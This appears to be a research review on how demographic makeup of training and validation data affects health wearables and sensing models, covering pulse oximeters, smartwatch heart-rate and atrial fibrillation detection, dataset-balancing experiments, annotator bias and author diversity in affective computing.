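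The Michigan figures date from January to July 2020 and the intensive-care figures from 2014 and 2015, so newer devices may perform differently. The records listed patients' race, not their skin tone, which varies a great deal within each group. Doctors also order arterial samples mainly for patients they are worried about, so the percentages would not apply to everyone who uses an oximeter. Neither the lack of skin-tone data nor the selection of patients easily explains a threefold difference that appeared in two separate sets of hospitals.

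FDA guidance from 2013 made it easy to miss an oximeter's larger errors on dark skin. It recommended testing the device on at least ten healthy people, including at least two with dark skin, or 15 percent of the sample if that was more. For an ordinary finger sensor, the root mean square error, a typical error that gives large errors extra weight, had to be no more than 3 percentage points across the whole sample. Suppose this error is 1.5 points for eight light-skinned volunteers and 4 points for two dark-skinned ones. The error for the whole sample is then √((8 × 1.5² + 2 × 4²) / 10), or about 2.2 points, so the device passes, although it would fail if tested only on the dark-skinned volunteers.

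In January 2025 the FDA issued draft guidance that would raise the recommended minimum sample to 150 people, spread across the range of skin tones. The FDA also proposed asking manufacturers to show that error does not differ much between skin tones. Under the draft, skin colour is graded on the ten-shade Monk scale and with an instrument, rather than by how easily people say they burn. Schipper and colleagues also argue for measuring melanin with an instrument, because the Fitzpatrick scale is only a rough guide to it. FDA guidance does not bind manufacturers, even in its final form.

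Consumer watches have been validated less thoroughly than hospital devices. Many of the blood-oxygen studies that Schipper and colleagues collected used a finger oximeter as the reference, so they may have missed the error that hospital records revealed. Kaplan and colleagues found no review that reported blood-oxygen accuracy for a specific consumer device.

A more diverse calibration sample would have reduced the oximeter's error but not eliminated it. Suppose the correct curves for light and dark skin lie 3 points apart. A curve fitted only to light-skinned volunteers reads 3 points too high on dark skin. A curve fitted to equal numbers of light- and dark-skinned volunteers reads 1.5 points too high on dark skin and 1.5 points too low on light skin. The second curve is safer, since a reading that is too low leads at worst to unnecessary oxygen or an extra blood test. Accurate readings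 for both groups require a device that corrects for pigment or a sensor that pigment affects less. Medtronic, which makes hospital oximeters, has announced FDA clearance for a processor designed to give more consistent readings across skin tones.

A diverse validation sample revealed the problem in 2005, when Bickler and colleagues reported that oximeters read too high in dark-skinned volunteers at low oxygen levels. The guidance that asked for two dark-skinned participants came eight years later, and the hospital study fifteen years later. The problem persisted more because no one was obliged to act on the evidence than because evidence was lacking.

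### Heart rate on darker skin

Wrist heart-rate sensors also rely on light, but they probably don't have the same flaw because they need only the timing of the pulse. Skin pigment can weaken the signal without shifting the beats, so it should cause errors only when the signal becomes too faint to pick out from the noise.

Most watches use green light, which works well during movement but penetrates dark skin poorly. Red light passes through melanin more easily and goes deeper, but it is more sensitive to movement, as Nelson and colleagues explain. Manufacturers therefore have to accept one of these weaknesses or compensate for it. According to Apple (2020), the Apple Watch compensates for a weak signal by increasing its light output, the sensitivity of its light detector and its sampling rate.

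Kaplan and colleagues found two reviews that reported less accurate heart rate readings on darker skin. In their results, they write that red light may help people with darker skin, but in their discussion they attribute the lower accuracy to red light and state that most wrist devices use it. The explanation in the results is more likely to be right, given the physics and Apple's statement that its heart sensor uses green LEDs.

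A 2020 experiment by Bent and colleagues is the best-known study to find no significant difference in accuracy by skin tone. They recruited 53 people spread evenly across the six Fitzpatrick skin types, which very few teams have done. They tested six devices while participants sat, breathed deeply, typed and walked. Accuracy did differ between devices, and errors were about 30 percent larger during activity than at rest. With about nine people of each skin type, a comparison between two types would reliably detect only a very large difference, of roughly 1.4 standard deviations. The study is good evidence that skin tone has no very large effect in the devices it tested, but it could easily have missed a modest one.

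Apple also found no difference across skin types in the accuracy of its algorithm for spotting irregular heart rhythms, based on 1.3 million short pulse recordings from 1,124 people. Nearly 5 percent of them, or about 55, had type VI skin, more people than Bent and colleagues tested in total. However, this evidence comes from the manufacturer and concerns heart rhythm, not heart rate. The watch also takes these recordings only when the wearer is still.

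By contrast, Kaetheeswaran and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Hung and colleagues that found less accurate heart-rate estimates during exercise in people with darker skin. The study was small and tested only one device, a Fitbit Charge 5, on 25 young adults at rest and on an exercise bike.

The studies may not conflict. At rest there is little noise, and a watch that turns up its light can still find the pulse on dark skin. During hard exercise the wrist moves and the sensor shifts, so the weaker signal from dark skin could matter much more. This would explain why a test on still wrists found no gap between skin types, a test that went no further than walking found no significant gap, and a test with cycling found one. The explanation is untested, but repeating the cycling experiment with at least 50 people of each skin type and several brands of watch would test it.

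For heart rate, then, diversity is most useful while engineers are still designing the sensor. They can adjust its light for dark skin only if they have tested it on dark skin. Once the watch is on sale, a varied sample can only measure the remaining error. Software might correct some of that error, but experiments are needed to show whether retraining on balanced data does so.

### Atrial fibrillation in older patients

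Atrial fibrillation can lead to strokes, often causes no symptoms and becomes more common with age, so older people have the most to gain from a watch that detects it. The Apple Watch's optical sensor checks the pulse in the background and alerts the wearer if the rhythm is repeatedly irregular. The wearer can also touch the watch's crown for 30 seconds to record a simple ECG, which software then classifies. A test's sensitivity is the share of true cases it catches.

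Canali, Ferretti and colleagues (2024), in *Wearable Technologies for Healthy Ageing*, give figures for the Apple Watch's sensitivity that do not match the study they cite. They write that sensitivity falls from 96 to 50 percent in people with a mean age of 76, and they attribute the fall to development data that contain too few older people. If the figures matched, this would be a clear example of an unrepresentative dataset harming a group.

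*Comparison of 2 Smart Watch Algorithms for Detection of Atrial Fibrillation* (Ford, Xie and colleagues, 2022) compared an Apple Watch Series 4 and a KardiaBand, a rival device, with a standard hospital ECG in 125 people recruited from a cardiology clinic, whose mean age was 76. The hospital ECG showed atrial fibrillation in 27 of them, according to Cardiovascular Business' *KardiaBand outperforms Apple Watch in diagnosing AFib*. The Apple Watch detected five of the 27 cases, a sensitivity of 19 percent, and the KardiaBand detected 24, a sensitivity of 89 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the Apple Watch's sensitivity is about 6 to 38 percent.

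The 96 may come from Apple's own validation of the second version of its ECG software, which had a sensitivity of 96.0 percent when inconclusive classifications were included. Canali and colleagues present their comparison as being about the Apple Heart Study, but that study tested a different feature, the background pulse check. It also could not have measured sensitivity. Of its 419,297 participants, only those who received an alert were sent an ECG patch, so nobody knows how many cases the watch missed. The study measured how often alerts were correct, which *Wearable Devices for Arrhythmia Detection* reports as 84 percent of the time.

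The source of the 50 percent figure is unclear. The nearest figure in Apple's report is 48 percent, from a group of 226 people who wore an ECG patch for about a week after receiving one alert. The patch found atrial fibrillation in 94 of them, and 45 of those 94 received a new alert from the watch that matched the patch. But Apple did not select this group by age.

A proper comparison must treat recordings that the software could not classify the same way in every study. Ford and colleagues evidently counted these as negative results, and so as misses in people who had atrial fibrillation. They report that 82 percent of the people whom the Apple Watch did not label as having atrial fibrillation did not have it. With 22 missed cases, that figure is possible only if the calculation counts at least 97 of the 98 people without the condition, including those with inconclusive results. The table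 applies the same rule to the other tests.

| Test | Participants | Cases of atrial fibrillation | Cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, first version of the ECG software | People with known atrial fibrillation and people with no known rhythm problem | 277 | 85% |
| Apple Watch in *Smartwatch Electrocardiograms for Automated and Manual Diagnosis of Atrial Fibrillation* | 100 patients in atrial fibrillation and 100 in normal rhythm, mean age 62 | 100 | 87% |
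| Apple Watch in the study by Ford and colleagues | Cardiology outpatients, mean age 76 | 27 | 19% |
| KardiaBand in the study by Ford and colleagues | The same outpatients | 27 | 89% |

(The study of 200 patients also gives a sensitivity of 99 percent with the unclassified recordings left out. Its own counts give 93, and it appears to have swapped the figure with the one for people in normal rhythm.)

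The real fall is therefore much larger than Canali and colleagues describe, but age may not be the cause. The KardiaBand did well on the same 27 people, so a wrist ECG can work in older people. The Apple Watch's recordings were also good enough, since overall accuracy rose from 65 to 87 percent when cardiologists read them alongside the software's classification. Ford and colleagues conclude that the classification software is at fault. They recruited only people aged 65 and over, according to HCPLive's *SMART WARS* (2022), so they had no younger group for comparison.

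According to Apple's report, the software could not classify 95 percent of recordings with a heart rate below 50 or above 150 beats per minute, and the figure was similar for bigeminy, a pattern in which every other beat comes early. Such conditions are probably more common among heart clinic patients than among the volunteers for Apple's first validation study, where only about 14 of 602 people had a rhythm that was neither normal nor atrial fibrillation.

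Other studies also suggest that the setting matters at least as much as age. *Wearables and Atrial Fibrillation* describes a neural network that detected the condition from Apple Watch data with 98 percent sensitivity in patients about to have their heart rhythm reset in hospital, but with 68 percent sensitivity in outpatients who said they had the condition. In *Accuracy and Usability of a Novel Algorithm for Detection of Irregular Pulse*, an algorithm reached 98 percent sensitivity in cardiology patients with a mean age of 71, but only nine of them were in atrial fibrillation, and the researchers had removed the noisy stretches of the recordings. The average sensitivity of 95 percent in *Accuracy of Smartwatches in the Detection of Atrial Fibrillation*, which pools earlier studies, is of limited help because almost all of the variation between those studies reflects real differences rather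 than chance.

A more varied sample could probably have prevented some of these misses. Cardiologists could read the recordings, so the information was there, and software can learn from more examples of unusual heart rhythms. But the sample mainly needed more medical variety. Adding healthy 76-year-olds with a steady pulse would have made Apple's data look more representative but taught the software little about the patients whose condition it missed. Some misses may also result from a deliberate choice to limit false alarms. By the same arithmetic as before, the watch gave at most one false alarm among the 98 people without the condition, and software designed to give so few will miss some cases no matter who is in its training data.

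The results are also getting old, since Ford and colleagues finished recruiting in March 2020 and the second version of Apple's software accepts a wider range of heart rates. *Enhanced Detection and Prompt Diagnosis of Atrial Fibrillation Using Apple Watch* (2026) reports a Dutch trial that randomly assigned 437 people aged 65 and over, all at raised risk of stroke, to six months with a smartwatch or to standard care. A medical team reviewed the watch's ECGs within a day instead of leaving the diagnosis to the software. The team found new atrial fibrillation in 21 of the 219 people with a watch, and doctors found it in 5 of the 218 without one. The trial could not count the episodes that the watch missed, but it showed that a watch can be useful to people in their seventies when a clinician reads the recordings, with no change to the sensor or to the data behind the software.

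## Experiments that change who is in the training data

A validation study can show that a device works worse for some people, but not whether different training data would have prevented it. To test this, researchers train the same model several times on data from different mixes of people, then test every version on the same group.

The effect of changing who is in the training data should depend on how the groups' signals differ. If men and women move their wrists in the same way when they brush their teeth, the mix makes no difference. If they move differently and a model can learn both patterns, adding the missing people should help. But the same signal can also mean different things in different groups. A slight arm swing, for example, may come from walking in an 80-year-old and from standing about in a student. A simple model then has to compromise, as a pulse oximeter does with its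 single calibration curve, and data that improves it for one group makes it worse for the other. There are published examples of all three outcomes, though many of the experiments involve too few people to tell them apart.

### Four people at a time

Ravi Nair, Schmid and colleagues (2023), in *Dataset Bias in Human Activity Recognition*, trained a neural network on four people at a time and tested it on everyone else in the same dataset. They used LARa, in which 14 people act out warehouse work, and MotionSense, in which 24 people walk, jog and sit with a phone in a front pocket. They sorted the participants into four types by gender and by whether they were older than the dataset's median age. The training sets ranged from four people of one type to one person of each type.

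Average accuracy rose as the training sets became more mixed, and it varied less from one set to the next. The researchers published these results as box plots, so the exact size of the gain is not given. In both datasets, however, networks trained on the fully mixed sets had lower F1 scores, which count both missed cases and false alarms for each activity. Ravi Nair and colleagues found that the network trained on mixed warehouse data tended to give nearly every recording the most common label, handling goods at mid-height. This can raise accuracy while the network gets worse at recognising every other activity, so the higher accuracy from the fully mixed sets may not be an improvement.

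The comparison also has a flaw that was hard to avoid with such small datasets. LARa includes only four younger women and four older men, so a uniform training set included everyone of its type. The network trained on it was then tested only on people of other types, while a network trained on a mixed set was tested on some people of every type. A fairer experiment would test every network on the same participants and report results by group.

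Height and weight were too closely correlated with gender to be treated as separate factors. Across both datasets, 16 of the 17 women were short and 18 of the 21 men were tall, relative to the median. An apparent effect of gender could therefore be an effect of height. Adding a tall woman and a short man would do more to separate the effects of gender and height than adding two people of typical build, which fits the team's advice to recruit people with extreme characteristics. Ravi Nair, Schmid and colleagues (2024) followed this up in *Representation Biases in Time-Series Human Activity Recognition with Small Sample Sizes* with a statistical method for finding such biases in existing small datasets.

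### Where balancing helps

Voice datasets are large enough for a cleaner experiment. In *EMO-Debias*, Lin, Chou and colleagues (2025) trained models to recognise emotion in two collections of English speech: MSP-Podcast, with 3,513 speakers, and CREMA-D, with 91 actors. In the podcasts, anger comes more often from men and sadness more often from women. The researchers built training sets with imbalances like these, increasing in steps from equal numbers of recordings from men and women to 40 from one gender for every one from the other. They left the test recordings unchanged. At a ratio of 20 to 1, the podcast training set had 3,357 angry recordings from men and 167 from women.

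They then compared how often the models recognized each emotion in men and in women. With balanced training data, the average gap between the genders was 0.08 for the podcasts and 0.10 for the actors. At a ratio of 40 to 1, the gap was 0.21 and 0.31. The overall F1 score changed little, from 0.41 to 0.42 for the podcasts and from 0.68 to 0.64 for the actors.

The likely reason is that the model learns a shortcut. If nearly all the angry voices in the training data are male, a low voice becomes a useful sign of anger, so the model misses angry women and mistakes calm men for angry ones. In balanced data the shortcut no longer works, and the model has to learn what anger sounds like in both men and women.

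Collecting balanced data is not always possible, so Lin and colleagues also tried to repair models trained on data with a 20 to 1 imbalance. The table gives some of their results, where a smaller gap and a higher F1 score are better.

| Training method | Podcast gap | Podcast F1 | Actor gap | Actor F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.65 |
| Discard recordings until the genders balance | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.60 |
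| Give the rarer gender's recordings more weight | 0.08 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.65 |
| Train the model to remove signs of gender | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Group recordings of the same emotion more tightly, without gender labels | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.64 |

Discarding recordings closed most of the gap but lowered the overall score. By the published counts, discarding would leave about 2,750 of the 29,000 podcast recordings, so the model had far less to learn from. Giving more weight to the rarer gender worked nearly as well and, for the actors, did not lower the overall score.

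Removing signs of gender made the gap much larger, even though the model then assigned each emotion to men and women at more similar rates. A team that measured fairness only by those rates would have thought the method had worked. Methods that did not use gender labels left larger gaps than the best methods that did, which is a practical reason to record participants' gender.

*Modeling speech emotion with label variance and analyzing performance across speakers* (2025) trained a model mostly on men's speech. The model did worse for women on both test sets, by 29 to 45 on one of them. The paper attributes this to the imbalance in the training data, but it had no model trained on balanced data for comparison.

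### Where balancing changes little

The overall share of women in a dataset seems to matter less than the share within each emotion, which Lin and colleagues skewed. *Metrics for Dataset Demographic Bias* (2023) trained face models on image sets ranging from no women to only women. How well the models recognised each expression changed only mildly, and only at the two extremes. Presumably a smile looks much the same on either gender, so a model can learn it from one and recognise it on the other.

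A dataset can therefore pass a headcount and still teach the shortcut. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues (2022), in *Gender Stereotyping Impact in Facial Expression Recognition*, found that the widely used FER+ face dataset is 50.1 percent female. But women make up only 36 percent of its angry faces and men only 39 percent of its happy ones. (A separate model guessed the genders, since FER+ does not record them.)

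Balancing can also fail because it leaves too little data. *Assessing Demographic Bias Transfer from Dataset to Model* (2022) reports an experiment that balanced FER+ by gender and, separately, by race. Gender balancing gave the lowest gender bias score, 0.073, only slightly below the 0.080 of the best unbalanced version. Race balancing left 2,506 images, about 8 percent of the dataset. The resulting model was less accurate than one trained on an unbalanced sample of similar size, and its racial bias score was slightly higher, at 0.457 against 0.447. Larger unbalanced samples improved both accuracy and the racial bias score. Discarding images to balance a dataset limits every group to the size of the smallest, so it can leave plenty of data when there are two large groups but too little when there are several small ones.

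Results from speech recognition, a task that does not involve emotion, are a reason not to read too much into such experiments. In *Exploring Gender Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Technology*, ElGhazaly, Mirheidari and colleagues (2025) took Whisper, a model already trained on a large amount of speech, and trained it further on eleven mixes of speakers, from all men to all women. Before this further training, Whisper got 11.7 percent of words wrong for women and 9.1 percent for men. Training on men alone lowered the error rates to 8.5 percent for women and 8.4 percent for men, the smallest gap of any mix. Training on women alone resulted in 7.6 percent for women and 9.5 percent for men.

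ElGhazaly and colleagues conclude that training data with 60 to 70 percent women gives the best compromise between accuracy and fairness. However, the error for all speakers rose from 7.6 percent with 70 percent women to 9.9 percent with 80 percent, and no plausible effect of gender would cause such a large change. The researchers report only one result for each mix, and the test recordings include only 33 speakers, so the differences between mixes are probably mostly due to chance. The clearest finding is that any further training on this kind of recording improved results for women, whatever the mix of men and women in it.

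*How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?* (2020) describes earlier work on identifying people from their faces, in which balanced training data narrowed the accuracy gap between men and women but did not close it.

### Older adults and activity recognition

The largest gap in activity recognition is between younger and older adults. In *Characterizing the Performance Gap in Human Activity Recognition for Older Adults*, Khayami, Hwang and colleagues compared 13 people aged 61 to 90, who wore a smartwatch through a week of ordinary life, with 14 younger people, who did set activities under supervision. They tested six kinds of neural network, whose F1 scores, averaged over lying, sitting, standing, walking and running, were 76 to 82 percent for the younger adults and 34 to 57 percent for the older ones. Each network scored 24 to 45 points lower on the older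 adults, and the networks that did best on the younger adults were not the best on the older ones.

A shortage of older people in the training data cannot explain this result. To get the older adults' scores, the researchers trained each network on twelve of the older adults and no younger people, then tested it on the thirteenth.

They also trained the networks on 46 students from a third dataset and tested them on both age groups, which allows a rough estimate of how much it helps to train on people of the same age. For the network with the smallest gap, the average score for older adults across the four activities included in both experiments was 57.5 percent when it was trained on students and 68 percent when it was trained on other older adults. The score for younger adults rose from 76 to 83.5 percent when the network was trained on their own dataset instead of the students'. Because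 the younger adults were close in age to the students, their gain of 7.5 points must come mainly from sharing the same study conditions. That leaves about 3 of the older adults' 10.5 points for age. The estimate rests on one network and a few people, but it suggests that recruiting older volunteers in the usual numbers would not have closed much of the gap.

Part of the gap comes from lying down, an activity on which the same network scored 13 percent for older adults and 70 percent for younger ones. Lying down made up less than 2 percent of the older adults' recordings, probably because they wore the watch only while awake. Excluding this activity narrows the gap from 24 points to about 15.

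The labels also cover different behaviour. Nearly all of the younger adults' walking was for leisure, compared with only 27 percent of the older adults' walking, which also included walking the dog and shopping. Khayami and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate age from these differences between the studies. The one older person in the younger adults' dataset, aged 62, scored about 21 points higher on average than the older group, so study conditions probably explain much of the gap. But this is one person, barely older than the youngest member of the older group.

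Describing the signal better before classifying it improved results, while using a newer or larger network did not reliably help. The researchers kept the final classifier the same and changed only its input. The older adults' score was 34 percent with raw motion data and 56 percent with 32 features that engineers had designed by hand, such as the rhythm and intensity of the movement. It rose to 69.5 percent with input from a network that had already learned general patterns of movement, without activity labels, from more than 100,000 people in the UK Biobank health study. This input also cut the gap from 41 points to 12. When the classifier learned from the students, the gap fell from 32 points to 19.

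Younger adults scored only about 2 points lower with the Biobank input than with their best input, and still higher than with raw data. The improvement for the other group therefore came with little loss for younger adults.

Khayami and colleagues' experiment does not test their suggestion that the Biobank's broad age range helped (45 percent of its participants are 65 or over). The Biobank is also very large and records daily life, and a network trained on the same amount of data from 30-year-olds might have done as well. The hand-designed features, which do not depend on who is in any dataset, account for more than half of the older adults' improvement. A stronger reason to think that variety matters is the team's finding that the intensity and rhythm of walking varied more among older adults than among younger adults, a range that twelve people cannot represent.

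Yfantidou and colleagues describe a system that uses motion sensors to screen for neurological disease. It misses more cases in younger people because its training data included few young people. It also misses more cases of stroke and brain injury in older adults, whose walking changes with age.

### Separate models for separate groups

If the same signal means different things in different groups, a team can train a separate model for each group or give one model each person's group as an input. Either approach lets the signal be interpreted differently for each group, but requires enough data from every group, including small ones.

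Meegahapola, Droz and colleagues (2022), in *Generalization and Personalization of Mobile Sensing-Based Mood Inference Models*, varied the countries in the training data. They collected phone data and about 330,000 mood reports from 678 students in China, Denmark, India, Italy, Mexico, Mongolia, Paraguay and the UK. Each model combined many decision trees to separate negative moods from neutral and positive ones. A model's score is the chance that it ranks a random negative report as more negative than a random neutral or positive one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

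Every approach performed close to chance on students who were not in the training data. Models trained in a single country averaged 0.51, a model trained on all eight countries scored 0.52, and one trained on equal numbers of reports from each country scored 0.53. Because none of the models worked, these scores do not show which mix of countries is best.

The researchers then added half of each test student's own reports to the training data. The scores rose to 0.85 for the single-country models, 0.83 for the pooled model and 0.81 for the balanced one. Meegahapola and colleagues conclude that single-country models are better. The advantage is smaller than it looks, because the 0.85 average gives Mexico's score of 0.98, from 20 students, the same weight as Italy's, from 240. Weighted by the number of students, the average is 0.84. When the models sorted moods into three classes, the single-country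 average was 0.84, but the paper gives the pooled model's score as 0.79 in one place and 0.86 in another.

Balancing the countries meant cutting each one down to 4,233 reports, the number from India, which left about a tenth of the data. A loss of two hundredths is small given that the other nine-tenths were discarded, but the results don't separate the effect of balance from the effect of having less data.

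Personal data made a much bigger difference than any choice of countries. The students sent nearly 490 reports each on average over four weeks, so a model that has seen half of someone's reports can probably recognise that person's habits and predict their usual mood. Country still mattered somewhat, since models trained in one country and then personalised to students in another scored only 0.66 to 0.73. The Italian model scored 0.76 in Denmark and 0.78 in the UK, but at most 0.70 outside Europe.

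Personalising to a group can go badly wrong. *Uncovering Bias in Personal Informatics* (Yfantidou, Sermpezis and colleagues, 2023) used step counts from 4,920 people in an earlier release of the My Heart Counts data. A neural network predicted each person's steps for the next day from the previous 48 hours. The researchers then divided the share of high-activity predictions in a minority group by the share in the majority, so a ratio of 1 means equal treatment. A common rule of thumb treats a ratio below 0.8 as unfair.

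This ratio reflects how often a group receives high predictions, not how accurate those predictions are. People with diabetes had the lowest ratio, people with joint problems were among the next lowest, and women were on the borderline. But people with diabetes were also less active in the data, so even a perfect forecast would give them fewer high predictions. Differences between the model's ratio and the ratio in the data are more useful for judging the model. People with high blood pressure, for example, were about as active as everyone else, but the model's predictions put them at a disadvantage. Leaving health and demographic details out of the input did not solve the problem, probably because walking patterns reveal them anyway. Ratios were usually worse for people who belonged to two minority groups, such as people with both diabetes and a heart condition.

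The researchers then retrained the network's last layer on each group separately. Accuracy did not improve noticeably for any group, and the ratios became worse for almost every characteristic. The version for people with diabetes predicted low activity every time, even for those who were active. This can happen when a model can't tell which days are highly active. If 40 percent of a group's days are, the model's best guess is "low" every day, which is right 60 percent of the time. A moderate difference between groups in the data then becomes an absolute difference in the predictions.

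Yfantidou and colleagues repeated part of the analysis on LifeSnaps, a dataset of 71 people, and found no significant differences, though the sample is small.

### Adding a group label and its costs

In *Illuminating the Unseen*, Zhang, Das Swain and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of giving a model information about a person's background as an input. They re-ran eight published methods for detecting depression from phone and Fitbit data, using data recorded between 2018 and 2021 from about 500 students at one institution. Several methods were barely better than guessing. Zhang and colleagues report gaps between groups in all eight, with fewer in the more accurate ones.

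One of the most accurate methods missed depression at different rates in first-generation college students and other students. When the researchers added first-generation status to its input, the difference was no longer statistically significant. But in the 2021 data, gender differences in accuracy and false alarms became significant, and the researchers say that fairness by sexual orientation also got worse.

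This is the clearest claim in sensing research that making a system fairer to one group can harm another, but the evidence for it is weak. The published tables contain no effect sizes, only what the researchers call adjusted p-values, and these look wrong. Their correction for multiple tests ranks five p-values and compares them with thresholds of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. Nearly every number in the tables is one of these five, so the researchers appear to have printed the thresholds instead of the results. They also made 60 comparisons before the change and 60 after it, with fewer than 200 students a year, so one significant result disappearing and two others appearing could easily be chance.

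A second experiment in the same paper used wristband data from 23 school pupils to predict how emotionally engaged they were in class, on a scale from 1 to 5. The model's average error for one language class differed from its error for the comparison class by 0.72 points. After the researchers added language class to the input, the difference fell to 0.24 and was no longer significant. Only two pupils in the study were in that class, so the added input nearly identified the individual pupil. The model was also less accurate for pupils who found the room too hot or too cold, and adding language class did not improve its accuracy for them.

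The trade-off is still plausible. A model with limited capacity that fits one group more closely may fit others less well, and the much larger speech experiment shows that balancing by discarding data can lower the overall score. But a trade-off is not inevitable, since the Biobank input helped older adults a great deal and barely hurt younger ones. The trade-off is most likely when a team has a small, fixed amount of data to divide among groups, as is usual in sensing.

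### Who writes the labels

Recruiting more people does not correct biased labels. *Understanding and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Facial Expression Recognition* (2021) examines four popular face datasets and finds that the person's gender affected whether annotators called a face happy, even when the two muscle movements that make up a smile were equally intense. Labels for many individual muscle movements showed no such bias. The researchers suggest that annotators judge emotion from the whole face, including the person's gender, but judge a muscle movement, such as a raised cheek, by looking at that part of the face.

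In face datasets, nobody knows what the person really felt. *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (2026) avoids this problem by using written text instead of sensing data. It used 1,001 descriptions of events that people had written about a given emotion, such as fear or joy. The researchers removed the word for the emotion from each description, and five annotators had to identify it. They were wrong 27.8 percent of the time for men's descriptions and 23.6 percent for women's. Taking the majority vote of the five, which removes random mistakes but not those that most annotators share, reduced the errors to 23.4 and 18.2 percent but did not narrow the gap.

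Changing the annotators can change the accuracy gap between men and women. *EMOVOME* (2024) compares models trained on the same spontaneous speech with different labels. With expert labels, the models were about 10 points more accurate for men than for women at judging both how positive and how intense the emotion was. With non-expert labels, they were 4.6 points more accurate for men on positivity and 1.9 points more accurate for women on intensity. Combining both sets of labels reduced the differences to 0.3 points on positivity and 1.4 on intensity. These smaller gaps don't prove that the combined labels are fairer, because if the researchers also tested the models on those labels, the models would score well for repeating the annotators' mistakes.

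Few experiments in sensing compare annotators by demographic background rather than expertise. *MOS-Bias* (2026), a paper on speech quality ratings, summarises research on text labelling, where annotators' gender, age and culture shifted their labels. It also warns that averaging the labels tends to favour the majority's view.

The most direct evidence on emotion in video comes from *ARBEE* (2018), a project on recognising emotion from body movement. As a quality check, *ARBEE* gave more than 300 online annotators the same nine clips. In comparisons of their numerical emotion ratings, ethnicity made a highly significant difference in 13 of 27 tests, whereas gender and age together did so in fewer than 8 of 54. The tests show that the groups disagreed but not by how much, and nine clips are too few to show which emotions they disagreed about. Still, sensing researchers often label their own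 recordings, so a team's ethnic make-up could affect what a model learns even when the people in the recordings stay the same.

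## Who the authors are and whom they study

Researchers recruit the participants and often label the recordings, so the make-up of a team could shape a dataset even when nobody intends it to. Researchers have counted both authors and participants by demographic group for parts of sensing. However, no study appears to have tested for an author–participant association, in which the gender or race of a sensing paper's authors predicts that of its participants. The closest evidence comes from exercise science and medicine.

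### Affective computing's authors

The best count of authors in sensing research covers affective computing. *Measuring and Fostering Diversity in Affective Computing Research* (Hupont, Tolan and colleagues, 2023) examines 1,175 papers published from 2011 to 2021 in the field's main journal (*IEEE Transactions on Affective Computing*) and at its main conference (ACII), along with the executive committee of its professional association. Women's share rose slowly but stayed below 40 percent in all three throughout the period. The committee had the lowest average share of women and the clearest improvement, which began in 2016.

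Women were first authors of 270 of the 712 conference papers (38 percent) and 133 of the 475 journal papers (28 percent). The journal total is 12 higher than the number of journal papers the team says it collected. The share of women differs by ten points between two outlets in one small field, which is a reason to distrust any single figure for "the share of women in AI".

Women were less common among last authors, who usually run the laboratory, than among first authors, who are usually junior researchers and did most of the work. Hupont and colleagues interpret this as a "leaky pipeline", in which women leave research before they reach senior posts. Their figures are also consistent with a time lag. A professor who ran a laboratory in 2015 probably began a doctorate in the 1980s or 1990s, when fewer women did, so there would be more men in senior posts even if women and men had left at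 the same rate. Only a study that follows the same people through their careers can separate these explanations. Either way, the person who approves the recruitment plan is more likely to be a man than is the person who carries it out.

American institutions contributed the most papers, followed closely by Chinese and then European ones. Latin America and Africa contributed almost none. At the conference, the mix of countries depended partly on the venue. China was a large contributor in 2015, when the meeting was in Xi'an, as were European countries in 2013 and 2019, when it was in Geneva and the UK. The 2021 conference was online, so nobody had to pay for travel, but its authors came from a narrower range of countries than usual. Hupont and colleagues suggest that people had tired of virtual events by the second year of the pandemic.

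An author's country here means the country of their employer, so a Kenyan researcher at a British university counts as British. Hupont, Gómez and colleagues (2022) point out in *Monitoring Diversity of AI Conferences* that this method favours rich countries, whose universities can afford AI research and conference fees.

The same group's earlier paper on the conference, *How diverse is the ACII community?* (2021), borrowed two indexes that ecologists use to measure the variety of species. The Shannon index, −Σ p ln p, where p is each group's share of the total, rises when there are more groups and when their shares are more even. The Pielou index is the Shannon index divided by the logarithm of the number of groups, and it runs from 0 (everyone belongs to one group) to 1 (all groups are the same size). A conference's gender index is the average of its Pielou scores for authors, organizers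 and keynote speakers.

These scores are easy to misread. If 30 percent of authors are women, the Pielou index is 0.88, which sounds close to equality. At 20 percent it is 0.72, and at 10 percent it is still 0.47. The index also doesn't show which gender is in the minority. All the keynote speakers at the 2021 conference were women, and an all-women panel scores 0, just as an all-men panel does. If women were 30 percent of the authors and organizers, the conference's gender index would be 0.92 with an evenly split panel and 0.59 with an all-women panel, so the panel with more women would give the lower score. Hupont and colleagues asked whether percentages would be easier to understand, and they used them for gender in the later study.

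By these indexes, the conference's gender diversity was relatively high for an AI conference, though still far from equal.

### Computing as a whole

Women make up a smaller share of AI as a whole than of affective computing. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, estimated in 2019 that women were about 14 percent of AI paper authors on the field's main preprint server. The European think tank interface estimated that women were 22 percent of people working in AI worldwide in 2024. The second figure counts the whole workforce, most of whom never publish, so comparing the two does not show that women's share rose.

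In *Gender trends in computer science authorship*, Wang, Stanovsky and colleagues (2019) analysed 11.8 million computer science papers and compared them with more than 140 million from other fields. They found progress towards gender parity, but if the trend of the previous fifty years continued, women would not equal men among computer science authors this century.

Published shares of women authors can be too high because of how researchers chose the papers. *Gender Disparities in Contributions, Leadership, and Collaboration* (2024) reports that women make up 33 percent of authors in software systems research, but the team selected 384 articles that each had at least one woman and one man among the authors, which excluded every all-male paper. If the 33 percent comes from those articles, the true share is lower.

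### Guessing gender from a name

Papers rarely state their authors' gender, so researchers usually infer it from first names, often with software such as NamSor. The software labels authors only as men or women, so it misclassifies every non-binary author. It can't classify authors who publish under initials, and it is less reliable for names that both men and women use. Many Chinese names also lose information about gender when authors write them in the Latin alphabet, which is a problem for studies of affective computing authors because China is one of the field's largest contributors.

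Bley, Mathez and colleagues (2025), in *Consideration of sex/gender aspects in cardiovascular clinical trials*, used a language model for the same task. Its answers matched a manual check on 92.8 percent of 668 names, and it did slightly worse on names of Asian heritage. A manual check is also partly guesswork, and Hupont and colleagues know of no study showing whether people do better than software. For affective computing, they corrected the software's output using authors' descriptions of themselves on their web pages and social media. They recommend that conferences ask authors when they register.

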